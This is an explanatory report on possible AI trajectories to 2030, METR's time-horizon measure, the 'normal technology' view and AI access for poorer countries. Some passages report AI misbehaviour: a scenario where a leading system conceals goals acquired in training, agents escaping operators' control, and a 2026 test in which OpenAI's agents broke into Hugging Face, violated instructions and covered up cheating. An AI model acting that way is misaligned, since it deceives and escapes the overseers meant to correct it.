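# What is at stake in advanced AI, and which global governance problems should come first

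## What AI could become by 2030

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the capacity of machines to reach goals by performing cognitive tasks such as reasoning, planning and recalling information. Within a few years the most capable systems have gone from answering questions in a chat window to writing software and working through long projects with little supervision. Governments now have to decide which of the resulting problems to tackle together, and which of those to tackle first. Much depends on how far the technology advances. In separate exercises in 2026, the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies) and the UK Government Office for Science described several trajectories that AI capability could follow to 2030. Progress slows on some of them and continues at its recent pace on others. On the most extreme it takes off, meaning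 that it accelerates sharply and leads to AI better than human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, images and other data, which gradually changes its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute behind frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010.

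Many frontier models now work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Most leading developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for abuse and cut users off. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models.

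### Capability, diffusion and impact

Arguments about the future of AI often fail to distinguish capability, diffusion and impact. Capability is what a system can do, usually as measured in tests. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into use by firms, governments and people. Impact is the consequence of that use, such as a new drug, a lost job or a successful attack on a power grid.

The use of AI can lag years behind its capabilities. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), only about one firm in four uses AI, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees do. Consumers have adopted it much faster, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had around 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Firms hesitate over reliability, legal liability and the work of reorganising themselves. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May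 2026 piece in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that a record test result that excited the technology world will not by itself persuade companies to give AI control.

Cost can also limit the use of AI, because an agent that can do a job may still be more expensive than a person. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, compared what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. The six AI models METR tested were cheaper only on budgets below a break-even point, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

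A stake is what people, firms or countries could gain or lose on a given trajectory. One government can largely manage some stakes on its own. If AI displaces workers, a state can retrain them, support their incomes and tax those who profit, even if the politics are difficult. A problem is global, as the term is used here, when its harms cross borders and no state can solve it alone. If one country requires its developers to build safeguards into their models, a developer elsewhere can still publish an open-weight model of similar strength. A user can remove that model's safeguards with a little further training, and a criminal group can then use it to attack hospitals anywhere. This is misuse, in which people use AI to cause harm. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct, is global for a similar reason, since such a system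 could copy itself to computers abroad. The Government Office for Science concludes that because development is global, no country can guarantee security unilaterally. Job losses also become partly a global problem if the profits from automation flow to companies in another country, where the government supporting the unemployed cannot tax them.

### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Both exercises draw on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the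 results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. It can take this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, meaning the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% is an average over tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

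The Government Office for Science reports that the 50% horizon of frontier models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the 4 minutes to GPT-4, which came out a year earlier, in March 2023, and the 12 hours to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The increase amounts to about seven and a half doublings, or one every three months if the count starts in 2024 and one every four to five months if it starts in 2023. The OECD paper uses a doubling time of seven months, which METR derived from a longer and earlier series of models.

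The 12-hour figure is imprecise. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set and left too few failures to establish an upper limit. METR (2026) had just expanded the set in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the most the tasks could measure, and METR posted a notice that measurements above that level were unreliable.

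Critics have attacked both the 50% success threshold and the tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. METR's own summary of public models in early 2026, cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour and a half at 80%. Those two figures put β in the formula at two-thirds. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the horizon at 95% success would be about nine minutes, although METR would need many more short tasks to check this. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

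Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He says that mistakes rarely carry a penalty in the tasks, that none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, and that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample. METR concedes much of this. It compares its testers to new hires who lack background knowledge of a project, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. But these objections cast more doubt on the measured level than on the upward trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, from very different starting points, so the continued doubling is worth taking seriously even though "12 hours" can't be trusted as a description of office work.

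A subtler problem is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This explains part of the rapid early growth, but not the growth beyond 30 minutes. In Lee's figures, OpenAI's o1 was already at 40 minutes in December 2024, and the rise from there to 12 hours implies a doubling every three to four months. Even 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, would imply a doubling roughly every five months.

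METR replaced the overstretched test on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models' judgement lags behind these capabilities. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

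### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues worked from evidence up to October 2025. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and consulted the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They then extended the time horizon trend in four ways, starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes.

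In the Progress Stalls scenario, the time horizon for software tasks doubles once more and then stops growing, at about 4 hours in mid-2030. People still have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the output. The scenario's historical parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off near 500 knots, when drag made faster flight impractical. AI adoption still spreads, because firms keep finding uses for the models they already have.

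The Progress Slows scenario assumes that each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so AI systems can handle 2-day tasks by 2030. They are useful assistants for well-scoped work, but people must define the task, give detailed guidance and review important decisions. Antibiotic research slowed in a similar way after the 1960s, once scientists had made the discoveries that were easy to make with existing methods.

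In the Progress Continues scenario, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months and reaches 24 days. A person sets the goal and the limits, and the system works largely on its own within them, including when it deals with other people. It still learns poorly from experience and works less well in the physical world than in purely digital settings.

In the Progress Accelerates scenario, each doubling of the horizon comes 10% faster than the last. The horizon passes one month, and the scenario gives no figure beyond that, on the view that the measure no longer means much. AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive abilities. It pursues broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change and works with people where necessary. AI-guided robots still largely lag behind human workers.

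Each "day" in these figures means 24 hours of human work, because a month is counted as 43,830 minutes, which includes every hour of the day and night. So 24 days is 576 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. The 2 days in the Progress Slows scenario are 48 hours, more than a full working week. The lengths also vary a great deal by field. Under Progress Slows, the method gives 17 days for difficult mathematics but only one hour for navigating websites.

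Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four paths. The specialists they interviewed mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but they had little confidence in their forecasts and considered a wide range plausible. Some thought superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even decades later. Developers could probably keep enlarging their training runs at the current rate until about 2030, when electricity supply would start to limit them. But nobody knows whether larger runs will keep improving models, or whether skills that models learn on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, will carry over to problems without them.

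The paper calls its assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster relatively arbitrary. At 30%, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034. Historical data cannot distinguish between rates this close together. AI could also follow more than one of these paths, advancing quickly until 2027 and then reaching a plateau.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The OECD paper is almost entirely about capability. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, added what people and states might do with it. Its scenarios, from June 2026, combine six uncertainties:

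- capability, or how fast AI improves and in which domains;
- distribution and model access, including how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how well open-weight models perform;
- security, which covers both misuse and whether AI stays under control;
- adoption;
- labour displacement, or whether AI replaces workers or mainly assists them;
- global cooperation.

The office developed the first version of the scenarios in 2023, consulting more than 70 experts. That version used five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that could not plausibly occur together, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 version, the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty from adoption, scored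 each uncertainty from 1 to 5, rewrote all the narratives and added a scenario with new themes, Augmented Growth. Because the experts chose for variety, the number of scenarios on a trajectory does not show how likely it is, and the office does not estimate likelihoods. The office also assumes that the UK government does not intervene, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario.

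**Slow Burn.** Progress slows after 2028 as developers run into limits in compute, specialised data and current model designs. AI adds little to growth, and a fall in AI company valuations slows the economy for a time. Job losses stay mostly within junior and routine roles. Attackers use AI, but defenders generally keep up. The United States and China keep competing without serious escalation.

In **Open Frontier**, capability is the same as in Slow Burn, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones. Businesses can adapt cheap models to their own needs, and the economy gains more. Technology firms, banks and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Cyberattacks improve faster than defences. States and criminal groups automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of agents altogether. The world largely splits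 into American and Chinese spheres of AI influence.

**Augmented Growth.** By 2030 AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that would take an experienced worker a month or more. UK economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and unemployment stays stable because people remain involved in most decisions and new roles appear. After dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards. Verification (checking whether a state or company keeps to an agreed limit) remains difficult, and suspicion grows that some countries are cheating.

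**Transformation Economy.** AI reaches the same level as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies supply most of the world, and employers use those companies' systems to replace staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Productivity rises, but the UK loses nearly all the expected growth because lower wages reduce spending and much of the profit goes abroad. The systems mostly behave as intended. International cooperation has its lowest score.

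In the **Take-Off** scenario, AI systems begin to automate AI research, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Economic growth matches the post-war boom, while unemployment exceeds recession levels. Developers have failed at alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The leading system runs critical infrastructure and conceals goals it acquired during training. Officials dismiss the warning signs because the United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War.

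The table compares the two exercises. Scores run from 1 to 5. A high score is good on security and cooperation, but on displacement it means more lost jobs.

| Trajectory | Hobbs and colleagues: scenario and software task length in 2030 at 50% success | Government Office for Science: scenario | Growth | Displacement | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Progress Stalls, 4 hours | No equivalent | – | – | – | – |
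| Slowing | Progress Slows, 2 days | Slow Burn | Minimal uplift | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Slowing | Progress Slows, 2 days | Open Frontier | Modest uplift | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuing | Progress Continues, 24 days | Augmented Growth | Boom | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Continuing | Progress Continues, 24 days | Transformation Economy | Gains almost cancelled out | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-off | Progress Accelerates, over 1 month | Take-Off | Post-war boom rates | 5 | 1 | 1 |

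The match is approximate. Even the lowest UK capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026, so Progress Stalls has no counterpart. It is more useful to compare UK scenarios with the same capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 on capability, but they are at opposite ends of the cooperation scale and two points apart on displacement. Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ just as much on security, mainly because of who can obtain powerful models. The office built in these contrasts deliberately, so they are not evidence that governments can choose their outcome at will, but they do mean that AI's impact cannot be predicted from capability alone.

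### Where AI stands in December 2026

The lowest of the OECD's paths, Progress Stalls, has AI plateau at the level of late 2025, and it was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month METR added its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which is three times the level the path projects for 2030. The comparison is not exact, because METR had changed its tasks. On the later chart, which Lee describes, GPT-5 stands at 3 hours, so an equivalent plateau would be at about 6 hours. The 12-hour estimate and the 16-hour estimate from May both exceed that.

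Progress could still slow from its present level. The OECD's task lengths are a poor guide to this possibility, because a model can exceed a slow scenario's 2030 figure before progress slows. The OECD's Progress Slows scenario has a figure of 48 hours, only about one and a half doublings from the 16 hours reached in May 2026. Frontier models would reach 48 hours around the end of 2026 if task length doubled every four months, or in the spring of 2027 if it doubled every seven. The UK slowdown scenario is a better guide to what a slowdown could now look like, because it begins after 2028 and from a higher level.

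METR's November results don't settle which trajectory AI will follow. The continued exponential growth on checkable work fits the continuing trajectory, and a separate METR study that month, also mentioned by Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The weak results on judgement resemble Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all code but skilled people keep their lead at strategy, goal-setting and sensitive decisions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised by the models' shortfall on open-ended work and wants much more research on it. Such research would help distinguish the trajectories, because completing longer software tasks could be enough to move the trend line past the one-month mark, while a take-off requires AI to beat experts at nearly everything, including deciding which research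 is worth doing.

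## The view that AI will spread like earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades, even if its capabilities keep growing quickly. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their view is both a median forecast and advice, because they think people's choices will largely determine how AI turns out.

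### Why capability is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and from adoption, the decision to use those products. Slides for a World Bank conference (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*) divide adoption into early use and adaptation. For example, large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. In early use, individuals make simple apps with the editor. Adaptation comes when software in general becomes highly personalised.

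Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Users have to learn what a tool is good for, which takes time but is fairly predictable. Changing an organisation or a law is harder, because many people must agree. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise are now obvious.

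They expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a machine.

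The argument about control also depends on limits outside the AI system. A bank can let an agent prepare payments but require an employee to send them, and making the agent more capable does not give it permission to send money. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI that improves its own design would become superintelligent, because a better design would not remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think these tasks, unlike chess, do not benefit from vast amounts of computation.

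On this view, evidence about the pace of change has to come from how AI is used, not from whether a model is impressive or disappointing. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, reports that Narayanan accepted one test in advance, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

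### How factories adopted electricity

The best-documented precedent is the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used it to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and the buildings had to be strong enough to support the shafts.

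In the 1870s, inventors developed the dynamo, which generates electricity from motion, and the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Around 1900, factories that switched to electric motors generally used "group drive", in which an electric motor turned the shafts and belts for a group of machines. Factory layouts changed little, so the gains were limited.

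The larger gains came from "unit drive", which spread in the 1920s and gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. They could also repair one section without stopping the others. Engineers had understood these advantages by 1900, but scrapping steam-powered plants that still worked made no sense. The best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries that needed new buildings anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment. David found that electrification took about forty years to reach half of factory power. Growth in manufacturing productivity then accelerated by five percentage points in the decade from 1919, which he linked to the installation of the new motors.

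A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its procedures is roughly at the group-drive stage. But one cause of the forty-year delay hardly applies to AI, because people use it on computers and phones they already own, and a developer can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of users in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this removes one bottleneck, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

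Economists and historians disagree about how far to rely on a single precedent. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls electrification a good choice of precedent but gives equal weight to two other episodes: the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended after about ten years. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, is suspicious of historical analogies for AI in general, because people tend to choose stories with reassuring endings. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies.

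Electric motors did not help to design better motors or reorganise the factories that used them, whereas AI could help firms with the kind of adaptation that made electrification slow. The history of electrification is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between AI's capability and its impact, but a much weaker reason to expect that delay to last forty years.

### Resilience and the case against restriction

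Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator first. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) acknowledge this and address misuse with a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Their main priority is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted.

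They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting dangerous capabilities to a few actors. It worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. Even so, it took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the core techniques are widely known and rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. They think American export controls on chips are a modest measure that may help preserve a lead, but not an effective way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. To do that, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones.

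Narayanan and Kapoor call such a system brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Once someone steals a restricted model, or a foreign developer publishes an equivalent, a country that relied on the restriction has little else to protect it. Restriction could also make society more dependent on a few suppliers. If only two or three companies are allowed to offer capable models, thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities will build on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will expose all its users at once. Competition reduces that danger, and wide access lets defenders use strong models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

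They also worry about political power. Their essay calls a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures need a stronger justification, and they tend to expand as each new generation of models raises the same fears. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

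Better evidence is another priority. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could have large effects in particular fields. They also want governments to measure how often people let AI do high-stakes work without proper supervision, which nobody currently does well. Helping people adopt AI matters too, because neither its benefits nor its defensive uses will come automatically.

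Governments can do much of this at home, for instance by securing hospitals' computers or training their own experts. The view therefore gives international agreements a smaller role than views that depend on common limits. Resilience is still a global concern, because an attack on one poorly defended country can spread to others, and countries need to share warnings quickly. Resilience also appeals to people who don't share the rest of the argument. The think tank IFP recommends investing in both resilience and technology to verify limits on AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, calls for resilience to be at the core of national AI strategy.

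The case against restriction is strongest for harms that begin small, because society has time to learn from them, and weaker for something like an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions. *Locked Down*, an essay on the politics of AI access, warns that developers are now applying the methods they perfected on software to the life sciences, and that without intervention, today's frontier risks will eventually come from open models on ordinary computers. A delay of a few months is therefore valuable if defenders use it to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that testing models before release could give defenders that time, and they consider voluntary testing a relatively mild intervention. But they also acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so a policy that relies on resilience could fail through neglect.

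### Software, war and mathematics in 2026

Software development is the clearest challenge to the claim that AI adoption is slow. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, reported in 2026 that 92% of developers used AI coding tools every month. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, agree that adoption in software has been "exceptionally rapid" but say it has not caused mass layoffs. They divide engineers' work into three stages: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product for which they are accountable. They say AI has mostly shortened the second stage. In a study they cite of 100,000 developers, coding agents increased lines of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%.

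Some companies blame AI for job cuts. The payments company Block did so in February 2026 when it announced 4,000 layoffs, although it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York requires employers planning mass layoffs to declare whether technology is a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had declared that it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Layoff figures omit people whom firms never hire. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may also under-report technology's role, and they cite Federal Reserve research in which employment of programmers kept growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

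The software case disproves any simple claim that people adopt AI slowly, but it supports the narrower claim that organisations can take much longer to benefit from a tool than people take to adopt it. Results also depend heavily on the organisation. In The Pragmatic Engineer's data, badly run organisations had twice as many incidents with AI, and well-run ones had half as many. Coding agents have been in wide use for only a year or two, so we can't yet tell whether organisations will take five years to adjust or thirty. Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond this evidence when they argue that deciding and delivering will resist automation however capable AI becomes. When METR asked models to design evaluations, it found that they still have poor judgement about what is worth building, but this is a limit of capability and could disappear. Accountability would then be the remaining barrier, and it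 would last only as long as laws and customers demanded it.

Military use of AI does not fit well with the claim that safety-critical fields adopt slowly. Anthropic signed a contract in June 2024 allowing the US Department of Defense to use its Claude models in classified settings, including active combat operations, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, an interview with a former White House adviser. That was less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Armed forces have reason to adopt quickly because they fear falling behind an enemy, while doctors have reason to be cautious because they face malpractice suits if they rely on a bad tool. So high stakes slow adoption only where someone has both the power and the incentive to insist on caution.

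The same contract tests the idea that institutions keep control by deciding what AI may do. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department ended the contract and designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies such as China's Huawei. People were making the decisions, but they disagreed about who had the right to make them, and the side with more power wanted fewer limits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI.

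A limit also has to hold in practice. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem "particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and favours familiar, limited remedies over sweeping ones. Even if so, agents at one of the world's leading developers violated their instructions and covered up cheating. Control was harder than the guide suggested, at least with OpenAI's precautions at the time.

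Mathematics is the best test of whether capability brings power by itself, because a proof needs no customers, licences or reorganised workplace. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes AI as beginning to work at the frontier of science, "sometimes autonomously". In fields where a computer can check the answer, capability can quickly turn into results. It is less clear whether these results amount to progress. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes an explosion of mathematical output and imagines a future in which mathematics stalls even though AI is far better at it than people. Litt, a mathematician, presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor asked in a July 2025 essay whether AI could slow science by increasing production without progress.

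### Agreement with the authors of "AI 2027"

In "AI 2027", a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI automates AI research and surpasses people within a few years. Its authors nonetheless joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

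Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They consider alignment unsolved and say that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the industry. Both also think that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the AI system to work even if alignment remains unsolved, but "AI 2027" predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

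Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it was doing so in mathematics by 2026. Proponents of the normal-technology view therefore underestimated how fast capability would grow, but this does not refute the view, which is mainly about what happens after a discovery.

They acknowledge in their guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something of that kind causes a sharp break. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In August, an essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concluded from two case studies that AI agents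 can't yet do open-ended AI research.

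## The view that access for poorer countries comes first

If the benefits of AI depend on adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they will come last to countries that lack the electricity, skills and institutions to adopt it. On this view, the largest stake is whether these benefits reach the roughly 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, and governments should start by closing the AI divide. The divide is the gap between countries in access to AI and in the ability to use it well.

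The fullest statement of the case is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026. Narayanan was one of its academic advisers. The Bank, which lends to developing countries, argues that these countries have too few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers, and that training more can take generations. AI could put some of their knowledge within reach of anyone with a phone, so the Bank says it could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank concedes that firm evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving services on a large scale is hard to find, so this is more a hope than an estimate. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, is more worried about delay. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain was about four times richer per person than India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times richer.

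AI has reached poorer countries unusually quickly. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, and the internet took about 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The poorest countries are still far behind. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, where far fewer people are online.

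### Jobs at risk and jobs that could gain

The Bank estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make a further 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group markedly more productive. The figure for high-income countries is 18.7%, according to the Bank's press release, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline carried. For every job at risk of automation, poorer countries therefore have 3.6 that could become more productive, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries.

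These estimates combine scores for how exposed each occupation's tasks are to generative AI with the mix of jobs in 137 countries. The researchers assume that AI will probably automate jobs with high exposure and assist people in jobs with medium exposure. Poorer countries score low mainly because so many of their people do manual work. The figures show what AI could do with today's jobs, not how many people will be dismissed. They also depend heavily on definitions. The International Monetary Fund, using a different measure, put the share of highly exposed jobs at up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, as The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reports. The Bank's own foreword says that AI could automate more than a third of jobs in rich countries, which doesn't match the 14.2% in the main text. The order of the countries is the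 same each time, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

Even countries with a low share of jobs at risk have reason for concern. A background study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, describes a "small buffer, big bottlenecks" pattern. As Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* explains, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so they may feel the pressure soon, while many who could benefit lack a reliable connection. The jobs at risk also tend to be better ones, such as clerical posts that have helped women and young people enter formal work. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* adds that people with the same job title do different work in different countries. In poorer countries they use computers less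 and do more routine or manual tasks, so AI can improve less of their work.

### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank advises governments to adopt AI first, then adapt it, and only later try to advance it. Adopting, which means using existing tools as they come, is the cheapest step, but a tool built elsewhere can fail. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients' demographics were different.

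Adapting means fitting AI to local languages, laws and working conditions, usually by building on a model that someone else has paid to train. The Bank expects most of the gains to come from adapting. Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them, which few countries can afford. Five American companies were expected to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual economic output. The Bank also advises most countries against owning every layer of the AI supply chain. It would prefer them to buy from several countries and make sure they can replace any one supplier.

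Much of this adaptation would use what the Bank calls small AI, which works where electricity, connections and devices are scarce. It can be a compact language model on a laptop, or a model that does one narrow job, such as Nuru, a phone application that diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf. Nuru works offline and has proved more accurate than agricultural advisers. Small AI can even be a large model in a distant data centre, if people can reach it by text or voice call from a basic phone. Compact models have improved quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, the smallest had 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a phone or laptop.

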